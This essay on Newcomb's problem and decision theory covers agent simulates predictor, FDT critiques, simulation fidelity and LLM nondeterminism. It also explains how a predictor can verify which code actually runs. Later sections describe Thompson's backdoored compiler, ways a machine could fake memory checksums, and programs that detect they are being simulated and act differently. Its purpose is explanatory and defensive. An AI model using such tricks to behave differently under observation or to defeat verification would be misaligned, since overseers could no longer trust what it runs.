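An agent that simply wants money has no reason to defy its predictor, but knowing the forecast can still cost it a lot. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem called agent simulates predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how powerful the agent is. The problem then goes as follows:

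1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The agent treats the forecast as a fixed fact. Whichever forecast it is, two boxes contain $1,000 more than one, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

The forecast and the agent's simulation of the predictor are both correct. But an agent without the computing power to calculate the forecast could have one-boxed and received $1,000,000, so having that power cost this agent $999,000.

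In the ordinary problem, a UDT agent one-boxes because the predictor's simulation is a second run of the agent's code. Here the predictor reasons about the agent instead of running it. The agent has also already calculated the forecast, and supposing that it will one-box doesn't change the result.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, makes this precise by giving either the agent or the predictor stronger axioms, which let it prove that the other's reasoning is sound, and giving the other a more powerful oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions no ordinary program could settle. The agent does well when it can prove that the forecast will match its choice but can't calculate the forecast, which is the case if it has the stronger axioms. It looks for a proof that it can get $1,001,000 and finds none, then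 finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and one-boxes. If they swap advantages, the agent can calculate the forecast. The predictor then proves that the agent will two-box whatever the forecast is, and leaves the box empty.

### Ways to get the million back

A program containing only `return "one box"` would get the million here, because even a weak predictor can read it. It is harder to find a general decision theory that leads a powerful agent to behave that predictably.

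Vladimir_Nesov suggests that the agent should avoid learning the forecast too early. In his version, the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it can't. The agent adopts a rule to take both boxes if it proves, within its first M steps of reasoning, that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent should never have to carry out this rule, because the predictor forecasts one-boxing only when it has a valid proof that the agent will one-box, and carrying out the rule would make the proof's conclusion false. So the agent can't discover a forecast of one-boxing within M steps. It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will forecast one-boxing, and it can act on that.

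Wei Dai objected that a simulation of the predictor is itself a proof of what the predictor forecasts, so an agent that searches all proofs up to that length must find it. Nesov replied that the agent does not search that far. M is small compared with what the agent could do, and the agent chooses as soon as it finds the conditional proof. Stopping early may also keep the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to follow. This answers Dai's objection if the conditional proof is short enough, but Nesov didn't prove that it is. He listed a formal proof that both sides would one-box as an open problem. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting, and Nesov conceded that he had not proposed a complete decision procedure.

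abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent choose its policy before it has done most of its thinking. He uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent can run the inductor to stage n, but it chooses a policy at a much earlier stage f(n). The policy says how to turn everything the agent will know at stage n into an action. If f is the natural logarithm, for example, an agent that can reach stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 14.

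The predictor runs its own inductor to stage g(n), which is earlier than n, so the agent can eventually calculate the forecast. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can simulate the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast at stage f(n), so it can recognize that a one-boxing policy will lead to a full box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can do slightly better than by always one-boxing. It can one-box just over 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise, for an average of just under $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence in one-boxing, the best policy is to one-box every time.

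The drawback is that somebody has to choose f. An agent that selects a policy too early may choose badly because its beliefs are still poor, while one that waits too long already knows the forecast. abramdemski calls his method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight into the problem, and his results describe only what happens as n grows without limit. In a later comment on the post, Martín Soto argues that no general solution to this trade-off exists, because an agent can't know which information it would be better off without until it has thought about that information. This seems right as a claim about all possible problems, but some choice of f might still work well for the problems an agent is likely to face.

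### Is the problem fair?

Some people think a decision theory shouldn't be blamed for losing here. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reaches it. No theory can win at every unfair problem, since somebody could always pay only agents that decide by picking the first option in alphabetical order. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, the forum user Chris_Leong asks whether agent simulates predictor meets this standard. The predictor can reliably forecast only agents simple enough for it, so the agent's algorithm seems to matter as well as its decision.

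The replies disagree about whether the problem is fair. One respondent had defined three more or less equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, and found that the agent-simulates-predictor problem fits none of them. He had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs without oracles. Another respondent imagines a long series of these problems, in which the predictor learns from all the earlier rounds. If an agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor will eventually expect it to one-box, whatever its source code, so only the policy matters and the problem looks fair.

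Another reply defends the agent-simulates-predictor problem because it resembles real bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever the human does, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. The human therefore gets $9 and the agent only $1, even though the agent is the better predictor. The stronger side loses in the same way in agent simulates predictor.

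Leong's doubt is justified by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set. The program `return "one box"` makes the same decision as a program that one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, but a weak predictor may fill the box only for the short one. However, the same is true of any Newcomb problem with an imperfect predictor, since it will be wrong about some programs and right about others that make the same choice. The weak predictor is also trying to forecast the decision, unlike the person who pays alphabetical choosers, who rewards a method for its own sake. An agent can help the predictor by being easier to forecast.

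jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, takes a much broader view of unfairness. He doubts that any problem is fair if others have the agent's source code or copies of the agent, which would rule out the ordinary Newcomb problem with a simulating predictor too. He would one-box against a predictor that relied on his own past behavior, if he expected to meet such predictors often, because his choice would affect later forecasts. But he thinks that nobody today has to make decisions while someone accurately simulates them. By the end of the post he accepts that an AI could be in that position, since its creators might keep copies of it. The commenter Vaniver replied that agents will probably reason about each other's source code fairly soon. He sees a point in calling a problem unfair only if doing badly in situations that never arise lets an agent do better in ones that do.

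Joar Skalse, another commenter, pointed to a different complaint about Newcomb's problem, from the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argues that an EDT agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a CDT agent chooses between nothing and $1,000. On this view, the EDT agent ends up richer because the predictor gave it better options, not because it chose better. Joyce's complaint applies even to a perfect predictor, whereas Leong's applies only to a predictor that lacks the computing time to run the agent to the end.

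## What must a simulation reproduce to give the right answer?

The fidelity condition requires the simulation to return A(x), where x is everything the agent has stored and everything it observes. A predictor with the right code and enough time to run it can still make a wrong forecast if it uses the wrong x, because it is then simulating the agent in a different situation. Some programs also depend on things that people rarely think of as input, such as the speed of the computer.

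### Everything besides the code

Each program in this table depends on something that the text of its code leaves open:

| What the run needs | What the program does | How the forecast goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Counts its own runs and one-boxes on odd-numbered ones | The predictor tests the original program, which raises the count by one |
| Observations | One-boxes if the room is warmer than 20 degrees | The simulated room is too cold |
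| Random numbers | One-boxes if its random number is even | The simulation draws a different number |
| Time | Thinks for one second, then takes the best option it has found | The predictor's computer is faster and finds a different option |
| Hardware | Adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one-boxes if the total is above 0.6 | The two computers add the numbers in a different order |

In the first row, the predictor runs the right code with the right memory. The forecast fails because the test run changes the memory of the program that will later choose. Testing a copy would avoid this.

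The time limit in the fourth row is in seconds, and a fast computer gets through more steps in a second than a slow one. A limit of a million steps would give the same result on any working computer. The predictor can safely use a faster computer if it stops the simulation after the number of steps the real agent will have time for.

The order of addition matters in the last row because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The total is exactly 0.6 on paper, but in the usual format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The program therefore one-boxes if the computer adds from the left and two-boxes if it adds from the right.

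A simulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect the decision. The five-line program A never checks the temperature, so the simulated room can be any temperature. But the predictor has to understand the code fairly well to know what it can leave out. If it can't tell, it has to reproduce everything that might matter.

### Random numbers

Many programs that seem to choose at random use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into numbers with no obvious pattern. Suppose a program multiplies its seed by 5, adds 3, divides by 16, and one-boxes if the remainder is even. With seed 7 it gets 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so it one-boxes. With seed 8 it gets 43, which leaves 11, so it two-boxes. The seed is part of the program's stored state, so a predictor that copies that state can forecast the choice with certainty.

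A private coin is a source of randomness, such as a quantum measurement, whose result the predictor can't learn before it fills the boxes. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox*, an essay from a research program in physics, points out that perfectly predicting a choice based on such a measurement would violate quantum mechanics.

If an agent uses a private coin to one-box with probability q, a predictor does best by always forecasting the likelier action. Its accuracy is then the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 50% for a fair coin. The stricter measure R is an accuracy that must be the same for both choices. Because the predictor can't see the coin, it forecasts one-boxing with the same probability f however the coin lands. It is therefore right about a fraction f of the one-boxing choices and 1 − f of the two-boxing choices. These are equal only when f is one half, so R is 50% for a loaded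 coin as well as a fair one.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between pseudorandomness and true randomness with a story in which Death perfectly forecasts which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and meets him there. Choosing a city with a pseudorandom generator doesn't help the man, because Death can forecast the generator too, but a truly random coin would give him a 50% chance of survival.

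In Newcomb's problem, an agent can profit from a private coin without trying to escape prediction. If the predictor always forecasts the likelier action, an agent that one-boxes 51% of the time always finds a full box and gets $1,000,490 on average. Nozick removes this advantage by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. The same agent then averages $490, because it gets nothing when it one-boxes and $1,000 when it two-boxes.

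Under the stipulation, the predictor must forecast whether the agent will randomize, which it can often do by reading the code. The payoff then depends partly on how the agent decides, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider problems of that kind unfair. Someone could answer that tossing a coin is itself a choice the agent makes. The stipulation also needs a definition of randomness, since a program that uses a pseudorandom generator is completely predictable to a predictor that has the seed but unpredictable to one that doesn't.

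### Language models at temperature zero

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The temperature setting controls how likely it is to pick a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature zero it always picks the highest, so the same weights and prompt should give the same answer every time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They repeated the request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight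 as "New York City".

The cause is the rounding problem in the last row of the table. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the scores very slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, although the model ran more slowly.

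On an ordinary server, a predictor with the model's weights, prompt and settings might still need to know how many other people will be using the server when the model chooses. This may not matter for a model that is very likely to begin its answer with "one box". It is more likely to matter for a model that reasons at length before choosing, because a small change in wording early on could lead to a different conclusion. The experiment used one prompt and counted any difference in wording, so we can't infer from it how often a model's decision would change.

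### Telling the simulated agent that the boxes are full

Program A one-boxes if its notice says that a predictor filled the opaque box, and otherwise two-boxes. When the predictor simulates A, it hasn't filled the box yet, because it needs the simulation's result first. If it gives the simulated A an accurate notice, saying that a predictor *will* fill the box after this run, the simulated A two-boxes. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The real A then gets the usual notice, takes only the opaque box and gets nothing.

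To forecast A correctly, the predictor must give the simulation the same notice that the real A will get, even though the notice is false at the time. The forum post *Omega lies* argues that the supposedly trustworthy predictor is therefore a liar. Its second example is a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a prize only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid after tails. To make that forecast after heads, the predictor tells a simulated agent that the coin landed tails. Unlike the notice about the boxes, which is only premature, this statement never becomes true.

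Commenters on the post proposed several ways to avoid the lie. One was for the predictor to forecast the choice without a simulation, as it can for program D by proving that the total is even. *Omega lies* anticipates this suggestion and says the predictor would then be estimating how the agent would react to false information from a source it trusts. That is true, but supposing something false in a proof doesn't deceive anyone. The predictor still has to reason about the notice the real agent will receive.

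The same commenter also suggested a notice that is true in both runs: either this is a simulation to find out what the agent will do, or this is reality and the predictor has already made its forecast. The predictor can use this notice as long as the agent receives it in both runs, but it may change the agent's choice. An agent that cares what happens inside simulations has different reasons from one that cares only about real money, and an agent that expects the simulation to end once it has answered might try to avoid answering. One reply was to stipulate that the simulated agent receives no money, so that neither choice benefits it.

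Another suggestion was that the predictor tells the truth about the simulated world, where a different coin did land tails. This works quite well for the coin, because the predictor can simulate one that lands tails. It works less well for the boxes, because the notice would be true in the simulated world only if a simulated predictor had forecast the simulated agent's choice. The simulated predictor might do this by running another simulation, but the notice in that simulation would raise the same problem.

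Constructor Theory argues for one-boxing from the agent's uncertainty about whether it is real or simulated. In its version, an automaton tries to get as many puppies as possible. Box B always contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the predictor forecasts that the automaton will open only A, and one if it forecasts that the automaton will open both. A perfect simulation has the same algorithm and inputs as the automaton, so neither can know which of them it is. Each must allow that the boxes may still be empty and that its choice will determine what goes into them. Both therefore open only box A, and the real automaton gets three puppies instead of two.

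This is similar to Neal's argument that CDT can recommend one-boxing, and it has the same limits. It applies only if the predictor runs the agent and the agent is the sort of system that considers whether it is in a simulation, which Program A is not.

### Agents that can tell the difference

A deterministic program that receives exactly the same x in the simulation and in reality returns the same action both times, however clever it is. To behave differently in the simulation, it needs some difference in x. Even a clock may be enough:

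```
def F(hour):
    if hour < 12:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

Suppose the predictor runs its simulation at 9 a.m. and the real F chooses at 3 p.m. If the simulation uses the predictor's clock, the simulated F one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box. In the afternoon the real F takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A predictor that had read the code would have set the simulated clock to 3 p.m.

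A difference in the code itself can have the same effect, even if it is in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program. Here the comment is the first line:

```
# unit 1
def G(listing):
    if listing == own_text():
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

G reads its own text, including the comment, and compares it with a listing that somebody shows it. A second program, unit 2, is identical except that its first line is `# unit 2`. Now suppose that the predictor simulates only unit 1, fills both units' boxes according to the result, and shows each of them a listing of the program that it simulated:

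1. The simulated unit 1 sees its own text and one-boxes, so the predictor fills the boxes.
2. The real unit 1 also sees its own text. It one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.
3. The real unit 2 sees a listing with a different first line. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Unit 1 can't get the extra $1,000 by copying unit 2's behavior. If its code made it two-box when it saw its own text, the simulated unit 1 would two-box as well, and the box would be empty. Unit 2 can safely two-box because it knows it isn't the program in the simulation. If the predictor had told unit 2 only that the simulated program used the same decision rule, unit 2 couldn't have ruled out being in the simulation and would have had a reason to one-box.

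Comments usually don't affect what a program does, but they can if the program reads its own text and compares it with something. If the two units can do this, they aren't copies for the purposes of prediction. The predictor could still forecast unit 2 perfectly well by simulating it with the listing it will actually see.

An input that doesn't exist yet when the predictor runs its simulation is harder to deal with. If the real notice includes the next day's newspaper headline, and the agent's choice depends on whether the headline has an even number of letters, the predictor has to forecast the headline as well. If it can't, the headline has the same effect as a private coin.

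### When the agent can see what is in the box

If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the result of the forecast before choosing, so the predictor needs a forecast that will still come true afterwards. Mathematicians call a self-consistent value of this kind a fixed point. For some agents it doesn't exist:

```
def H(box):
    if box == "full":
        return "two boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
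```

If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and H sees the million and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and H takes only the empty box. The forecast is wrong either way. Program E also did the opposite of what its predictor forecast, but it had to run the predictor's code first, whereas H only has to see whether the box is full.

An agent facing a box that is either full or empty has four possible policies:

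| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Two-boxing |
| One box | Two boxes | Either |
| Two boxes | One box | Neither |

The third policy has two fixed points. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000. If it forecasts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Both forecasts are accurate, so perfect accuracy doesn't determine what this agent gets.

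Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both difficulties with a different rule. Their predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box *on seeing that both are full*. The simulation always receives the same input, a full box, so the predictor never has to look for a fixed point. Agents with the first or third policy get $1,000,000, and those that always take both boxes get $1,000. H gets nothing, because the predictor correctly forecasts that H would take both boxes if it saw a full box, so it leaves the box empty and H never sees it full.

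Under this rule, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes when both are full, because the agent can see that doing so yields $1,000 more. FDT recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the value of each policy for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and the figures are easy to check for an agent that takes both boxes whenever it sees an empty one:

- If the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, it gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average.
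- If it two-boxes on seeing a full box, it gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

The FDT agent sees the million and still reasons that its present thoughts may be part of the predictor's simulation. If those thoughts lead to two-boxing, the real box is probably empty.

This makes it important to say exactly what the simulated agent sees. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if its simulation of the agent chose the right-hand box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees the bomb and a note saying that the predictor forecast that the agent would take the right-hand box. MacAskill says that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends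 taking the left-hand box and burning to death, which he considers a serious objection to the theory.

A commenter asked whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it does, MacAskill's account of FDT is right, because an agent that would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb will almost never see one. If the simulated agent sees an empty left-hand box, the predictor never examines what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. FDT then gives no reason to take the bomb, and the agent should pay the $100. So FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill didn't specify, although his conclusion stands if it sees the bomb and the note.

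### What counts as the same function?

A prediction is accurate on one occasion if it matches the agent's output. A machine that always prints "one box" correctly predicts A when `trust` is 99, but it would still print "one box" if somebody rewrote A to two-box.

FDT requires a closer connection. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. They imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her notes depend on its output, because she would have written something different if it had shown something different. If the calculator is pink and another one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, their colors don't depend on each other in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein,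 2017) likewise describes FDT as considering multiple implementations of one mathematical function.

Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the predictor have an accurate representation of the agent's function, which may be a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. The predictor doesn't have to literally run the function. By this standard, a proof that D one-boxes would presumably count, even though the predictor wouldn't add up the trillion twos.

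MacAskill objects that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, it is running the same algorithm with different notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether FDT recommends one-boxing or two-boxing depends on how we interpret the symbols in the predictor's simulation.

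The objection does little to weaken the fidelity condition, because something has to connect the simulation's output to the box, and that connection determines what the output means. If a minus sign makes the predictor's machinery fill the box, then in this setting a minus sign is a forecast of one-boxing, and we can check it against what the agent does. Engineers rely on similar comparisons. D, a commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority, in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of them. The circuit compares their commands, so nobody has to decide what algorithm each autopilot is "really" running.

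FDT is harder to apply, because it requires identifying every process that depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill points out that most theories of physical computation map physical states to computational ones, and that many such mappings are possible. If some part of the US economy happened to match the FDT algorithm, an FDT agent that imagined choosing differently would also have to imagine a different economy.

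A good theory of when a physical system computes would help, but philosophers and scientists have not agreed on one (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, *When does a physical system compute?*, 2013). Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, describes the mechanistic view as a particularly promising attempt. On this view, roughly, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule. This would probably exclude the economy, but it may not settle the case of the two calculators, since both are mechanisms for doing arithmetic.

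abramdemski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, replied that other decision theories face the same indeterminacy. EDT, for instance, has serious trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. He also said that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that UDT gives clear answers for one-player games whose possible moves form a tree. The tree marks every point at which the agent's policy applies, so nobody has to look for copies of the agent in the physical world. This is a good answer for problems that come with a tree, but somebody still has to decide whether the predictor's simulation belongs in it.

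### How similar is similar enough?

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can change abruptly for no good reason. Suppose that some physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that another agent looks for the condition, expects people who have it to one-box, and fills their boxes. This agent seems to be a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. Other agents fall between these cases because they only partly understand what they are doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in such an agent could change what it is rational for the person facing the boxes to choose.

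One possible answer is to treat dependence as a matter of degree. A defender of UDT in the comments on *Omega lies* says that it doesn't sort things into copies and non-copies. It estimates how strong the logical correlation is between the agent's decision and other things in the world. Suppose, then, that the forecast depends on the agent's decision with probability c, and is otherwise fixed independently. One-boxing raises the chance of a full box by c and gives up $1,000, so its advantage over two-boxing is:

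c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The recommendation changes when c is 0.001. The two choices are worth the same at that point, so a small change in the predictor only slightly changes what the agent could gain or lose. EDT's recommendation changes in the same way when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

This answers the complaint about abruptness well, but it doesn't tell us how to find c. Another commenter objected that UDT relies on a component for estimating logical correlations that nobody knows how to build, much as CDT would need one for finding copies. The defender answered that every agent has to handle uncertainty about mathematics anyway, for example to decide whether to look for a fast solution to a hard problem.

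Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if we knew exactly what function the predictor was computing. FDT requires us to consider what would happen if the function returned a different output. This is mathematically impossible, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

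Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change. The comparison helps somewhat, but mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that has already worked out its choice has to imagine something it knows to be false.

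Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when we suppose that it answers one problem differently. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The question matters for simulation because the simulated agent and the real one may receive slightly different inputs. An FDT agent treats its choices after different observations as different outputs of the function, so a simulation shown the wrong notice computes a different output from the one the real agent is choosing.

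Schwarz imagines a person who is deciding whether to have children and would be miserable if they did. The person has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the person would probably never have been born, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children. A commenter called James replied that the father can't have faced the same problem, because his own existence didn't depend on his choice in the way that his child's does. Schwarz answered that the person only needs reason to believe that the problems were the same, and asked for a proper application of FDT in place of informal remarks. We could check whether two runs of a program had identical inputs, but the father's and child's inputs certainly differed, and FDT has no settled rule for deciding which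 differences matter.

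## How can a predictor know that the code it examined is the code that will act?

A perfect simulation of program A doesn't help a predictor if the machine in front of the boxes runs a different program. The predictor has to learn which program the machine runs by observation, as it would learn the machine's weight, because a code listing is only someone's claim about what that program is.

Suppose again that `trust` is 99 and that the predictor has a listing of A, so it forecasts one-boxing. The machine could still take both boxes for any of these reasons:

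| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| False listing | The owner handed over A, but the machine has always held a different program |
| Faulty translation | The listing is the true source, but the compiler or the hardware treats `>= 90` as `>= 100` |
| Later change | The machine held A during the examination, and somebody changed 90 to 100 afterwards |
| Hidden code | The machine runs A exactly as listed, but a second program replaces its answer with "two boxes" |

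In every row, the predictor fills the opaque box and the machine's owner collects $1,001,000, so the owner has a reason to arrange one of these failures.

### Comparing files

A predictor can check whether its copy of the code is the same as the file on the agent's machine by comparing the hashes of the two files. A hash is a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. With a good calculation such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

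The second hash is the weak point. If the predictor gets it from the machine itself, a machine set up to deceive can keep an unused copy of A and report that copy's hash. Removing the storage and reading it on another computer is safer, if the owner allows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even inspectors with access to the code could struggle to be confident that it is the code actually running.

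A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the processor follows. To check that the installed binary came from the source it examined, the predictor can compile that source with the same compiler and settings, then compare the hash of the result with the hash of the installed binary. This works only if the compiler always produces the same binary from the same source, and some don't because they insert the date. A match rules out a false listing only if the compiler translates the source faithfully.

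### Thompson's compiler

A dishonest compiler can pass this check. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, explains how to build one whose own source code looks innocent. His target was the program that checks passwords on the Unix operating system, but program A would do as well:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognizes A, it translates `>= 90` as `>= 100`.
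2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler recognizes its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler it is producing.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

Anyone who now reads the compiler's source finds nothing wrong. But they have to compile it with the installed binary, which puts both rules back. If the predictor rebuilds A with this compiler, it gets the same altered binary as the owner, so the hashes match.

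Compilers can also retain information this way for innocent reasons. Thompson's example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab. A programmer has to write the tab's code, 11, into the compiler's source once and compile it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, and each new compiler gets the number from the binary that compiled it.

*Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson did carry out the attack on colleagues. A mistake in the hidden rules made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself, and somebody noticed. Criminals have also used infected compilers. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, mentions cases involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

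The same post links to a defense called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. The predictor compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the binaries differ, the predictor has reason to be suspicious. The predictor still has to trust that nobody planted the same rules in both compilers.

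Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He noted that an attacker could plant the rules at a lower level, such as the processor's microcode, where they would be almost impossible to detect. This is a strong argument against relying on source code alone, but running a program can sometimes reveal changes that reading its source would miss. For example, a predictor that ran the altered binary of A with `trust` at 99 would see it take both boxes.

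### Asking the machine for evidence

A predictor that can't open the machine can send it a challenge. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a scheme called SWATT, in which the challenge is a random seed. The machine uses the seed to read its memory in a random order and returns a checksum, a number that depends on everything it read. The predictor knows what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the correct checksum. A machine that runs other code and keeps a clean copy of A elsewhere has to redirect its reads to the copy, which takes slightly longer. The order is random because the other code could otherwise move into parts of the memory that the machine has already read.

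The predictor therefore has to know how quickly the machine would answer if it were running the unaltered code. *Attestation Waves* (2021) lists the processor's clock speed and instruction set and the memory's size and layout among the details needed. A machine that is faster than its owner admits has time to run altered code and still answer when expected, and so may one that can send the challenge to a faster computer. Ordinary network delays can easily hide the small difference in time between a genuine answer and a faked one.

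Remote attestation by trusted hardware relies on a secret key instead of a stopwatch:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes what others need to recognize the chip's signature.
2. When the owner loads a program, the chip calculates its hash.
3. The predictor sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number.
5. The predictor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the binary it examined.

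The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old signature. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested a language model with 8 billion weights on a chip with such protection. The protection reduced tokens per second by about 15% with one request, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. They note that attestation moves trust from the company running the model to the chip's manufacturer. The predictor must believe that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody has extracted the key. It must also check that the program can't be altered after loading, because the chip calculated the hash when the program was loaded.

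### Proving that a program produced an output

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip. The owner first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the program and its weights without revealing them. After running the program, the owner produces a proof that the committed program returned a particular output for a particular input. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else. The predictor can check the proof much faster than it could rerun the program, and if the mathematics is sound, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

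These proofs are very slow to produce for large programs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights. If "one box" is two tokens, proving that the model chose it would take about an hour and a half. For another system, the paper gives an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a slightly larger model, plus 23 days of preparation.

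In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also has to fill the box at step 3, before the program runs at step 4 and anyone can prove what it returned. The predictor could still announce that it will pay only if a valid proof accompanies the choice. But it would have to make the proven output operate the boxes, because otherwise an owner could run A to get the proof and then take both boxes by hand.

### Repeating the run

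A predictor with its own copy of the code can run it on the input the agent received and compare its result with the agent's. For a deterministic program on an ordinary computer, any difference shows that something is wrong. For language models, rounding differences of the kind Horace He and colleagues found can make the results differ even when the code is unaltered. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system designed to remove these differences. In its developers' test, 10,000 runs on two computers with the same type of chip matched exactly, but a different type of chip produced slightly different scores.

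Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences between the company's output and the verifier's. Many models choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the company that runs the model reveals the seed for the noise, a verifier can add the same noise to its own scores. Over 98% of tokens then match, and where they don't, the verifier measures how far the company's token scores below the verifier's first choice. With 300 tokens of output, the verifier could detect almost perfectly whether somebody had compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Some smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and a few were hard to detect if the verifier had to allow for several types of hardware that an honest company might use.

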